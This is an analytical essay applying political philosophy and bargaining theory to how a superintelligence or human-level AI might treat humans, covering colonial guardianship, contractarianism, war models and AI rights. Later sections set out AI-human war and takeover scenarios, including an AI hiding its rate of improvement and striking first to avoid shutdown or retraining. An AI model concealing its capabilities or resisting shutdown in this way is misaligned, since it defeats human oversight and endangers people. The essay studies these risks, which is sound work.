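The Covenant set no date for any territory's independence. Iraq became independent in 1932, though Britain kept air bases there. The last French troops left Syria in 1946, and Nauru became independent in 1968. South Africa refused to give up South West Africa even after the United Nations ended its mandate in 1966. The territory became independent as Namibia in 1990.

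In 1960 the UN General Assembly rejected the reasoning behind trusteeship. Resolution 1514 declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It passed by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States.

The Belgian Congo had become independent less than six months earlier, with fewer than thirty university graduates. Its army mutinied within a week, Belgian troops intervened, and its richest province declared independence with Belgian help. Congo's lack of preparation made independence more dangerous, but it was also a result of Belgian rule, and more Belgian rule might not have fixed it. Belgium had controlled the schools for half a century, and when a Belgian professor proposed in 1955 to prepare the country for independence over thirty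 years, many Belgians thought this recklessly fast.

### If the gap were real

In each of these cases, the people who claimed to be superior, or others on their side, judged how large the gap was. They also gained land, labour or minerals by finding it large. A court that appoints a guardian is supposed to have nothing to gain from its decision, and it can end the guardianship if the guardian steals. The League's commission came closest to this role, but it had to leave enforcement to the governments it supervised.

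However, the gaps in these cases were false or greatly exaggerated. Las Casas could answer Sepúlveda by describing what native people had built. The gap between humans and a superintelligence would be real, and an honest court might confirm it. The history of empire is therefore good evidence against trusting people who claim to be superior and profit from the claim, but it can't show that guardianship would be wrong if the claim were true.

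Some lessons of colonial rule would still apply if the wards really were less able. Colonial guardians delayed independence because they gained from ruling, and they could have had the same motive with less able wards. A superintelligence might want nothing from us, but a company that owned one and ran a government through it probably would want something. Wards can also become less able because someone else makes their decisions, as happened in the Congo. This could be worse with a guardian that was better at everything, because people would have less reason to practise making decisions themselves.

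Resolution 1514 doesn't depend on equal ability either. It says that poor preparation is no excuse for delaying independence, without claiming that every colony was well prepared. Someone could extend this principle to humans and a superintelligence, and say that people may govern themselves badly if they want to. But the states that voted for the resolution were thinking of peoples who could learn to govern as well as anyone else, and they might have voted differently if they had expected the gap in ability to be permanent.

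Mill and the League of Nations both justified tutelage as temporary, ending once people were ready. A superintelligence that expected to stay ahead of us couldn't honestly promise to end it, unless it planned to enhance us. Without such a plan, its claim would be closer to Aristotle's, that some people should have a master all their lives. It could avoid that claim by accepting a threshold of competence and agreeing that adults who can manage their own affairs already meet it.

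## Why would a stronger agent respect one that cannot resist?

A superintelligence might accept that ordinary adults can run their own lives and still see no reason to let them. People leave their neighbours' property alone partly because the neighbours could fight back, call the police or refuse to help them later. According to one tradition in political philosophy, justice depends on people being able to harm one another or withhold help. If that is right, a ruler who could not be harmed and needed no help would have no duties of justice to anyone.

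### The weakest can kill the strongest

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are equal in the way that matters most for their safety, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who feel threatened. He thought people's minds were even more equal than their bodies, because prudence comes from experience and everyone gains experience at about the same rate.

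This equality first makes people dangerous to each other. If two people want the same field, both have some hope of getting it, and neither can trust the other to hold back. The safest course for each is to strike first and keep subduing others until nobody left is a threat. But this keeps nobody safe for long, since even the strongest person's enemies could band together. Hobbes therefore thought everyone has reason to give up the right to attack, but only if others do too. He also thought that promises bind people only because they fear the consequences of breaking them.

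Later in the book, Hobbes argued that God's right to rule comes from his irresistible power, not from having created us, and that a man with such power would have had the same right.

In "Of Justice", a section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that we have rules of justice, mainly about property and promises, only because they are useful. He thought that nobody would need property if everything were abundant, and that people may take whatever keeps them alive after a shipwreck.

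Hume then imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never make us regret mistreating them. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and they would own things only as long as we let them. Nor would we form a society with them, because a society "supposes a degree of equality".

Hume wrote that this is plainly our situation with animals. He added that Europeans were tempted to imagine they were in the same situation with the native peoples of the Americas, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". So in his own example, the kindness that was supposed to protect the weak disappeared along with justice.

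The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that people differ in strength and even more in intellect, but no one can dominate the others for long without help, since even the strongest have to sleep. Hart thought this rough equality made rules against violence necessary, because everyone is in danger without them. It also makes law possible, because the people willing to keep the rules can usually overpower those who break them. If some individuals were vastly stronger, trying to punish them could be as dangerous as leaving them alone, and the weak would have to submit to them "on the best terms they could make". Hart saw something similar among states, whose unequal strength had confined international law to matters they did not consider vital.

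Hart also noticed that equal individual strength doesn't protect everyone. Slaves were individually about as strong as their masters, but the masters were armed and organised. A legal system needs enough willing supporters, and they can use it to keep everyone else subordinate. So people's protection depends on their ability to resist together. A superintelligence would make such resistance harder and, unlike a human ruler, wouldn't be vulnerable while asleep.

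### When restraint lapses

Suppose a stronger agent could gain an amount *G* by taking what a weaker one has. The weaker agent could respond by inflicting harm *H* and withholding help worth *W*. If the stronger agent cares only about its own gains, it has reason to hold back when

*H* + *W* > *G*.

As *H* and *W* shrink, smaller gains become worth taking. When both are zero, any gain is worth taking. If mutual restraint exists only because each side can hurt or help the other, it ends when one side can do neither.

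The stronger agent may still not attack, since it may want nothing that the weaker one has. But the weaker agent can't rely on being useful for protection. An ox is useful to a farmer, who can make it pull a plough by prodding it with a stick. The farmer has reason to keep the ox fed, but no reason to seek its consent. Providing help protects the weaker agent, as it does in trade, only if that agent can refuse to provide it.

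### Bargaining with someone much stronger

The economist James Buchanan tried to explain how selfish people could come to respect each other's property, without assuming that they start as equals. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people sharing an island that has no laws. Each divides their effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing the other's. Eventually they reach a point where neither can do better by changing only their own behavior. Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution".

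Guarding and stealing produce nothing, so both people could gain by agreeing to do less of them. Buchanan calls this a disarmament agreement, and property rights grow out of it. The terms depend on how well each person would have done without a deal. A bad farmer who is a good thief may have to be given some of the other's goods before he will agree to stop.

A much stronger person may be able to kill a weaker one, but may prefer to let him work and then take what he produces. Buchanan accepts that the two might then agree to something like a slave contract. Suppose a weak man grows ten baskets of fruit, and a strong man takes eight of them but spends effort worth three baskets on guarding him. Both are better off if the weak man agrees to hand over seven baskets without a fight, because he then keeps three instead of two, and the strong man is left with seven instead of five.

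The weak man has bargaining power only because guarding him takes the strong man three baskets' worth of effort. If guarding him took no effort, no deal could benefit them both, and the strong man would keep taking eight. Even when they can make a deal, it may not last. In Buchanan's two-person case, each side keeps its word because the other would retaliate, but a man who can't retaliate can't stop his master from taking more than the agreed seven baskets.

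Buchanan was trying to explain how rights could arise, not to endorse every contract people might sign. The foreword to *The Limits of Liberty* describes his deepest concern as respect for individual autonomy, which it calls "Kantian, not Hobbesian", but nothing in his model makes the slave contract wrong.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to rule out such contracts while still reasoning from self-interest. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that people do best by becoming the kind of people who keep fair agreements, because others will cooperate only with those they can trust. He also thought that bargaining should start from a position that respects the Lockean proviso, which forbids people to make others worse off except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that "worse off" means worse off than if the other person had been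 absent. Without the strong man, the weak man would have kept all ten baskets, so the strong man may not treat his theft of eight as the starting point.

Gauthier's reason for the proviso is that people won't willingly keep a bargain forced on them once the force is gone. That gives a stronger agent a reason to respect the proviso only if it needs willing cooperation. Gauthier accepted this, writing that among unequals one side may gain most by coercing the other, and that his theory would give it no reason to refrain. He pointed out that people benefit from horses without cooperating with them.

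His argument also depends on people being able to tell, at least better than chance, who is trustworthy. An agent very good at influencing others might get all the benefits of trust just by seeming trustworthy.

Eggers, in *A challenge to contractarianism*, corrects a common misunderstanding of theories like Gauthier's. The agreement in these theories is hypothetical, so being unable to agree to anything doesn't by itself exclude infants or animals. But even in a hypothetical agreement, self-interest gives the other parties no reason to include the powerless if they would gain nothing by doing so.

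### Duties that don't depend on power

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the philosopher Brian Barry called this approach "justice as mutual advantage". He objected that people normally think justice matters most when power is very unequal, which is when these theories stop applying. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum made the related criticism that social contract theories conflate the question of who makes the rules with the question of whom the rules are for. A woman with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to bargain, and her care may always cost more than she produces. She still needs the rules' protection, probably more than the people who wrote them do.

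Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a rational being, however strong or weak, merely as a means to our own ends. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he applied this idea to colonies. He argued that Europeans could settle among peoples who herded or hunted over open country only by contract, and that the contract must not take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance. He rejected the excuse that taking the land by force would make the world better.

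T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. The weak man can reasonably reject a principle that lets strong people take his fruit, and his reason is just as good if he can't resist.

John Rawls asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance". The philosopher Peter Carruthers explains in *Contractualism and Animals* that people behind the veil know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own qualities, such as their intelligence. Few would agree to the slave contract if they might turn out to be the slave.

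However, Rawls also adopted part of Hume's view. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he assumed that questions of justice arise among people whose powers are similar enough that none can dominate the rest. Nussbaum considers this a serious flaw because it leaves out some of the people who most need justice. It seems possible to drop the assumption and keep the veil, since the veil is meant to stop people from exploiting their advantages. But then people need a reason other than self-interest to go behind it, and the strong man, who knows that he is strong, would have to care about fairness already.

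### Having a duty and wanting to keep it

Whether a stronger agent has a duty to respect weaker ones is a separate question from whether it has any motive to do so. Gauthier tried to answer both by showing that acting morally serves an agent's own interests. If Kant or Scanlon is right, the stronger agent still has the duty when respecting others no longer serves its interests, but then the weaker agents can't rely on its self-interest to protect them.

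Arneson (1999) notes in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* that almost everyone agrees that humans have equal basic moral status, whatever their intelligence. But an agent that didn't share this belief, or didn't care about it, could ignore it.

An agent that reasoned better than we do would not necessarily behave better. Kant thought that reason alone could motivate moral action, because any rational agent can recognise the moral law and act on it. But he also thought that people often know their duty and fail to do it, and a very capable agent can still have terrible aims.

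Scanlon thinks the motive is instead people's desire to be able to justify their actions to others. An agent without this desire might know exactly which of its actions it couldn't justify, and do them anyway.

Once the weaker side can no longer hurt the stronger agent or withhold anything it needs, the stronger agent's motive for respecting the weaker side has to come from its own values. Powerful third parties can help, as when the police protect a baby, but then the baby's safety depends on what the police and the voters value. If a superintelligence had no rivals, nobody could step in, so its alignment would have to replace the fear of retaliation that helps keep people honest with each other.

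### How people treat animals

Human treatment of animals is the best existing test of how well a stronger party's values protect a weaker one. A bull can injure a farmer, but cattle can't organise a revolt or refuse to be milked until conditions improve. When animals are protected for their own sake, it is because people care about them and either restrain themselves or pass laws that restrain others.

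Some people care how animals are treated, even though animals cannot retaliate. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012. But people also kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, mostly chickens, and many of these animals spend their lives in crowded sheds.

In 2018, about 63% of voters in California supported a measure that required more space for hens, pigs and calves. In 2022, about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming, which would have set much stricter standards, including for imported food. Two votes in different places don't prove much, but they fit a common pattern in which people support better treatment of animals until it becomes expensive.

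The protection is also uneven. Pigs appear to be about as intelligent as dogs, but many people who would never hurt a dog buy pork from pigs that hardly had room to turn around. The difference comes more from people's affection for dogs than from anything pigs lack.

Wealth seems to have made people both more willing to protect animals and more able to eat them. Rich countries have some of the strictest animal welfare laws. But humans have become much richer since 1961, and they now produce about five times as much meat, although the population has grown only about two and a half times. A superintelligence may therefore not treat humans kindly, even if it is so rich that it would give up almost nothing by doing so.

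Theories that base duties on reason don't give animals much protection either. Kant thought that a man who shot his dog once it was too old to work would not wrong the dog, though he would damage his own capacity for kindness. Carruthers's lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals*, set out the case that neither Rawls's contract nor Scanlon's test would give animals basic rights, because only rational agents take part in making the rules. Rawls's veil of ignorance could hide people's species as well as their intelligence, but anyone who changed it that way would already have decided that animals count. Nussbaum thinks they do, and argues that we owe them justice as well as kindness.

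Humans ruled by a superintelligence would be rational but unable to resist, which would make them closer to Hume's imaginary creatures than to hens, so Kant's and Scanlon's arguments would cover them. But the people who fought for animal welfare laws had feelings that probably evolved for looking after children and getting along with each other, and a machine would have something similar only if its training had produced it. Unlike hens, humans could tell a superintelligence what they objected to. This might spare them many of its mistakes if it cared about them, but otherwise it might use what they said to work out how to keep them quiet.

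## Why are power splits between unequal agents unstable?

Most unequal agents can still hurt each other. Rebels can usually burn something the government wants to keep, and a small country can inflict heavy losses on an invader. Yet such agents often fight instead of finding a division of power that suits them both and sticking to it.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats the central puzzle about war as why states fight when both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever the war would have settled and keeping what it would have destroyed. To explain a war, we therefore have to show why the two sides didn't agree on a division they both preferred to fighting, or why they didn't keep to it. It isn't enough to show that they wanted the same territory or that one of them expected to win.

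Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Now suppose one of them would win nine times out of ten. The stronger person expects to gain $70 from fighting, and the weaker one expects to lose $10. Both would do better with a split of $80 and $20, or even $99 and $1, than by fighting. In general, if the stronger side wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives the stronger side a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. A large capability gap makes the terms worse for the weaker side, but it doesn't by itself explain why they would fight.

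Fearon gives two main explanations. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russia underestimated the Japanese army. Japan couldn't just announce that its army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and revealing its plans would have made winning harder.

This explains why wars start better than it explains how long they last, since each side learns the other's strength by fighting. A quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, as Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. Learning more can also make a state more willing to fight. Britain understood Hitler's aims better in 1939 than it had a year earlier, and decided it would rather fight him than satisfy him.

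Fearon's second explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides, but both know that one of them will later have reason to break it. He imagines two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than have a shoot-out. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though, so without a sheriff, neither can make a promise that the other should believe. Meeting repeatedly doesn't solve this, because a dead gunslinger can't punish the other for breaking a promise.

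Disputes that seem impossible to split, such as which of two princes gets a throne, are also commitment problems. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the princes could hold a lottery instead of fighting, with odds that matched their chances in a war. But the loser might raise an army anyway.

### A duel between partners

*The Instability of Power Sharing* (Brams and Kilgour, 2007) models power-sharing agreements as a duel much like the gunslingers'. Two parties, A and B, have agreed to divide assets worth 1, with a share *a* going to A and the rest to B. An attack by A eliminates B with probability *p*, and an attack by B eliminates A with probability *q*. A party that survives an attack shoots back. If one party eliminates the other, it takes everything, and if both survive, they return to the old split.

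When A attacks first, it wins everything with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), both shots miss and A still has its share. So attacking first is worth

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*a*.

Suppose A has 60% of the assets and a 50% chance of eliminating B, and B has a 20% chance of eliminating A. Attacking first is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.74 to A, compared with 0.60 for keeping the deal, so A attacks.

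B would rather keep the deal, since its share is worth 0.40 and attacking first is worth 0.36. But B can work out that A is going to attack. If B waits, it can expect only 0.26, so B should try to attack first too.

Perhaps A's share was just too small. To see whether some other split would satisfy both parties, let *S* be the chance that an exchange of fire eliminates at least one of them, so that *S* = *p* + *q* − *pq*. Rearranging the payoffs shows that A prefers to keep the deal only if

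*aS* ≥ *p*,

and B prefers to keep it only if

(1 − *a*)*S* ≥ *q*.

Adding the two conditions gives *S* ≥ *p* + *q*. But *S* is smaller than *p* + *q* because we subtracted *pq*, so the conditions can't both hold. In the example, *S* is 0.6. A wants at least 0.5/0.6 of the assets, or about 83%, and B wants at least 0.2/0.6, or about 33%, which adds up to about 117%.

The extra demand comes from cases where both parties would have hit their target. Whoever shoots first wins those cases, and each party counts them as its own wins when it considers shooting first.

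This argument doesn't depend on the parties being unequal. Two equally good shots with half the assets each would also race to attack. Brams and Kilgour find that the parties would still do so if they expected to receive income from the arrangement forever, however much they cared about the future. This doesn't contradict Fearon, because fighting destroys nothing in this version of the duel, so the parties save nothing by avoiding it.

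### When fighting does damage

Brams and Kilgour then suppose that an exchange of fire in which both parties survive destroys part of their future income. They measure this by the discounted damage, *R*, which is the fraction of income lost multiplied by how much the parties value next period's income relative to this period's. It runs from 0 to 1. A now keeps the deal if

*a* − *p* ≥ *a*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *R*).

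In the example, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.24(1 − *R*), so A holds back only if *R* is at least about 0.58. If the parties value next year's income at 90% of this year's, A holds back only if an inconclusive fight would destroy at least about 65% of next year's income.

A split that matched the parties' strength better would need less damage to keep it stable. The same conditions imply that some split satisfies both parties whenever *R* is at least *pq*/((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)), which is 0.25 here. But at that minimum, A would have to get about 71% of the assets instead of 60%.

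If A's chance of eliminating B is greater than its share, the left side of the condition is negative, and no amount of damage will stop A from attacking. So a party that is nearly certain to win will accept only a split that gives it nearly everything. If A's chance is 95%, B's is 2% and *R* is 0.5, the only splits that both would keep leave B with between about 2.1% and 2.6% of the assets.

Damage can't deter a likely winner in the duel because Brams and Kilgour assume that a successful first shot leaves the assets intact. Real victory usually destroys some of the prize, so this result is less general than it looks. If winning destroyed 30% of the prize in the original one-round duel, attacking would be worth 0.59 to A, so A would keep its 0.60 instead of attacking.

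The parties in the duel also care only about their average result. Attacking gives A a 10% chance of being eliminated, and a cautious party might not risk that for a gain of 0.14. No courts or allies punish an attacker, and A places no value on B's welfare. These assumptions make conflict more likely than it would be in many real partnerships. But Brams and Kilgour also assume that a party's share doesn't affect how well it shoots. A faction that received the army in a power-sharing deal would become more dangerous to its partner, which would make the deal harder to keep.

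During the Cold War, the superpowers signed more arms agreements as their missiles became more accurate, although, judging by the duel, better aim should have made both keener to shoot. Brams and Kilgour explain this by the enormous damage a nuclear war would have done and by the use of satellites, which made cheating easier to detect. Both sides also had missiles on submarines, so even a very accurate first strike couldn't have destroyed the other's ability to retaliate.

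### When one side is getting stronger

Unlike in the duel, the parties' chances of winning change over time in Powell's model. Two states divide an income of 1 per period. Whoever wins a war takes all the income from then on, but the war destroys a share *c* of it. The states value a unit of income next period at *d*<sub>1</sub> times a unit this period. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*, and a war in any later period with a higher probability, *p*<sub>2</sub>.

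The declining state can fight now, while its chances are still good. If it waits, the best it can hope for is all of this period's income, and after that whatever remains once the rising state has received as much as it could then get by fighting. Comparing the two, the declining state attacks when

(1 − *c*)(*d*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*) > *c*.

The left side measures how much the rising state's prospects are about to improve, and the right side is what a war would destroy.

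Suppose a war destroys 10% of the income, *d*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 0.2 to 0.8. The left side is 0.468, far more than 0.1, so the declining state attacks. All present and future income is worth 10 in today's terms. Fighting now gives the declining state 7.2 on average, while waiting gives it at most about 3.5. If the rising state's chance were to reach only 0.3, the left side would be 0.063. Waiting could then be worth nearly 7.6, and the two states could reach a deal.

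The rising state would like to prevent the declining state's attack by promising to be generous later. But once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise, and the declining state knows this. The declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. Fearon stresses that it needn't expect anyone to attack it in future.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the rising state still goes from 0.2 to 0.8, but in equal steps, and the declining state always gets the best terms its rival would accept without a fight. The declining state would still attack at once if the rise took six periods, but if it took twelve, it would do better to wait, because it could take most of the income while it was still stronger.

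Powell shows that the gunslingers face a version of the same problem. A gunslinger who decides to talk gives the other a chance to draw first, which briefly shifts the balance of power against him.

A strong state may also attack because peace is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war while it still had the advantage. For example, a state might have 90% of the income it divides with a rival, and a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the total. The state does better to keep the peace if guarding against the rival costs 5% of the total every period, but to attack if it costs 15%, because victory would end the expense.

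### Bargaining over power itself

If the declining state fears how powerful its rival will become, the rival could agree to limit its own power. In the example, a rising state that could hold its chance of winning at 0.34 would avoid the war and expect about 2.75 in today's terms, compared with 1.8 if the declining state attacked. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves that two states never fight in a simple model of this kind if they can divide the sources of power as freely as they divide the prize. This holds no matter how fast power would otherwise have shifted.

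States do make such deals. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it agreed to limit its navy and scrapped battleships it had built or begun. Chadefaux adds that we probably underestimate how common such restraint is, because a state that expects its growth to provoke a war may quietly decide not to grow. But the treaty didn't hold for long. Japan, which had also signed it, withdrew in the 1930s and attacked both countries in 1941.

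One way these deals can fail is that some sources of power can't be transferred. A state can scrap a ship, but it can't hand over its training, morale or knowledge. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, since knowledge wins few wars without territory, people and weapons. That is a good answer for a small state like Luxembourg, but it is less reassuring about an agent that knows more than everyone else and could use its knowledge to acquire weapons.

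Some sources of power, such as a country's first nuclear weapon, don't come in small pieces. Others are valuable for their own sake. China is unlikely to give up economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, even though growth will also pay for a larger army.

A concession can also make the side that receives it stronger and so lead to further demands. In a 1996 paper that Powell discusses, Fearon found that the other side may still keep conceding. If each piece of land adds only a little power, the stronger side can make a series of demands, each small enough that the other side prefers giving in to fighting. The split then keeps changing without a war. If one piece of land brings a sudden large advantage, as a mountain pass might, the other side may fight to keep it. Powell calculates that the jump in the chance of winning has to be fairly large to guarantee a war, at least 11 percentage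 points if the war would destroy 10% of the prize.

*Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) asks when a ruler who could take more power would choose not to. In the model, a ruler divides a country's income with an opposition that sometimes gets a chance to rebel. These chances are rarer when the ruler is stronger. When the opposition can't rebel, the ruler keeps all the income and may get an opportunity to become stronger, up to a physical limit that depends on factors such as geography and military technology.

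If the ruler's power couldn't change, there would be peace only under a very strong or a very weak ruler. A very strong ruler can buy off rebels with small payments because they would probably lose a fight. A very weak ruler faces threats so often that the opposition collects a payment nearly every period and has little reason to risk fighting. Under a ruler of intermediate strength, the opposition has a fair chance of winning now but may wait years for another chance. The ruler can't offer enough in one period to make up for passing up that chance, and the opposition has no reason to believe promises of later payments.

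When the ruler can grow stronger, the outcome depends partly on the physical limit to its power. If that limit is extremely high or extremely low, the ruler takes as much power as it can and never shares it. Peace may follow, though the opposition may rebel before the ruler reaches the limit. For some limits in between, the ruler knows that taking everything would provoke a rebellion, and may stop earlier. But unless the limit is fairly low, this works only if each side expects the other to respect the same stopping point. If they distrust each other, the opposition rebels because it expects the ruler to take more, and the ruler takes more because it expects a rebellion.

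A technology that made rulers almost unbeatable could end power sharing without causing a war, because a ruler who kept to an agreed limit for fear of rebellion would no longer have to.

### Peace because the weaker side gives way

Large gaps in power do not appear to make wars between states more likely. In *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), the political scientist Stuart Bremer compared pairs of states between 1816 and 1965 and found that wars were less likely to start when one state was overwhelmingly stronger than when the two were closer to equal. Other factors, including whether the states shared a border and whether they were allies, mattered more. Later work by Bruce Russett and John Oneal also found that a large imbalance of power made military disputes less likely. This fits Hobbes's view that rough equality makes people dangerous to each other.

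But these studies count wars and disputes, and a weak state can avoid a war by giving the strong one what it wants. In March 1939 the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, gave in to Hitler's threats in Berlin, and German troops occupied the Czech lands with almost no fighting. Lists of wars leave out this occupation, even though Czechoslovakia ceased to exist.

We should therefore distinguish a stable hierarchy from a stable split. In a stable hierarchy, the weaker side yields whenever the stronger one insists, while in a stable split it keeps something the stronger side wants and could probably take. The finding that very unequal states seldom fight is good evidence that hierarchies can be stable, but it is little evidence either way about splits.

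In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All three agreed, under treaties that promised to respect their independence. The bases made resistance even less practical, and the Soviet Union occupied all three countries the following June. Finland refused similar demands and fought. It lost the war and about a tenth of its territory but stayed independent. Fearon suggests that small states sometimes fight wars they expect to lose to show that they would be hard to subjugate. The Finns could easily have lost everything, but conceding peacefully turned out worse for the Baltic states than fighting did for Finland.

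Some power splits between very unequal agents do last. Canada has kept its territory for well over a century beside a country that now has about eight times its population. If the United States attacked, it would lose allies, trade and the support of many of its own citizens, and the duel doesn't include these losses.

There is some evidence that shifts in power cause wars. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. However, this is one historian's reading of a small number of wars, and it leaves out shifts that passed peacefully, such as the United States overtaking Britain.

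Powell is cautious about the evidence for his own theory. The shift in power has to be larger than everything the two sides would save by avoiding a war, which seems like a lot, and a state that sees its rival growing can often respond by spending more on weapons. The best statistical support he finds comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power try to make their policies hard to reverse. He thinks this evidence has limited relevance to places without strong institutions, where power doesn't change hands through a few seats in a legislature. A study of 30 randomly chosen civil wars found they were more likely to end when foreign support for one side changed. Powell calls the overall importance of shifting power an open question.

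Even a correct theory might not predict particular wars. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many states face commitment problems and never fight, and chance may determine which ones do.

### Humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies these ideas to AI systems with roughly human abilities, aims that conflict with ours, and enough combined power to fight a human state. Conflicting aims wouldn't be enough to cause a war, since both sides would lose by fighting and could share resources instead. But Goldstein thinks the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially large.

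Humans and AI systems might disagree about who would win a war between them. Multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to how well an AI system would fight, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. People might also assume that machines will always be docile, and so feel certain of winning. Each side would have some reason to bluff, and the other would find the bluff hard to detect.

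Shifts in power could be even more of a problem. AI systems improve as developers give them more data and computing power, and new abilities sometimes appear suddenly. AI systems could also speed up their own improvement. States rarely go from a 20% chance of winning a war to an 80% chance within a few years, but an AI system might. Humans would then have a reason to act before the AI system grew stronger, and an AI system that expected this would have a reason to act first.

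People might also lose little by acting early. If shutting down a rising AI system lost them 1% of what was at stake instead of 10%, then in Powell's formula a rise in the system's chance of winning from 20% to 24% would be enough to make them shut it down. This is reassuring for people who want to stay in control, but it gives a system with aims of its own a reason to hide how fast it is improving.

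Humans and AI systems could try to bargain over power itself, as the naval powers did in 1922. Goldstein expects two of the main disputes to be over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may switch them off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a right to improve a little would let AI systems become a little more powerful. Chadefaux's result suggests more hope, since small, divisible changes in power are the easiest to trade. But each side would need to be able to check that the other was keeping the bargain. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, whereas an AI system might improve through software changes that outsiders couldn't see.

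If a war did start, it might be hard to limit. Human enemies often settle on limits without discussing them, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. Goldstein, following the economist Thomas Schelling, calls these focal points. They usually work because each side has something similar to lose. An army may spare the enemy's cities partly to protect its own, but AI systems might have no cities or civilians, and biological weapons wouldn't harm them. Their data centres might also be inside human cities, so that people couldn't attack them without killing other people.

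Goldstein treats humanity and AI as two sides, but AI systems built by rival companies could have conflicting aims. Goldstein replies that AI systems wouldn't need a single government to fight, since loosely organised groups fight civil wars. That seems right, but some AI systems might still join with humans against the others, whereas neither party in the duel has allies. Goldstein proposes remedies, including legal rights for AI systems, to make a deal easier to reach and keep.

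Goldstein leaves out AI systems that are vastly stronger than humans, because they wouldn't bargain with humans, just as people don't bargain with ants. If the pattern among states carried over, the risk of war would be highest while the two sides were fairly evenly matched, and would fall as the AI systems pulled ahead. By then, humans might give in whenever the AI systems insisted. In the duel, an opponent with a 99.9% chance of winning never settles for less than 99.9% of the assets. Humans could therefore keep more than 0.1% only if the AI systems wanted them to have it, or if taking it would destroy something the AI systems valued.

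## What could make an unequal arrangement last?

Trade can give a stronger agent something to lose by fighting. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people could protect themselves by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and their interests often differ from their customers'. The proposal is meant for AI systems whose abilities fall within a wide range around human level and whose aims differ somewhat from ours.

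### Trade and rights

The law now treats an AI system as its owner's property. An owner who finds that a system has slightly wrong aims has strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the owner. A system that expected this would have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either tries to disable the other permanently or leaves it alone, and then add the option of trading under enforceable contracts.

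| | Without contracts | With contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, from repeated trade |

Without contracts, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000, though they could have had 3,000.

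People could promise not to delete AI systems while still making them work. In one version of the game, the AI systems then get 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get from a war, and people get 3,500. But this depends heavily on the numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people couldn't give the AI systems the 1,000 they need without doing worse than by leaving them alone. People also give up something with every such concession, so AI systems would have reason to expect people to withdraw it later.

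The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to fight, because the winner of a fight would leave no court to enforce it. Small trades are easier to enforce. People might give an AI system some computing time in return for a vaccine, and a court could award damages if either side failed to deliver. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack.

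This makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack too, since 1,000 is more than 0. If lasting peace is worth *V* to each side, trading is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will also trade is greater than

1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

If peace is worth 5,500, each side has to be at least 67% sure that the other will keep it, compared with 10% if peace is worth 14,000. Profitable trade can therefore make up for a lot of distrust, at least while the gain from attacking stays the same. But trade also makes both sides richer, so an attacker has more to seize.

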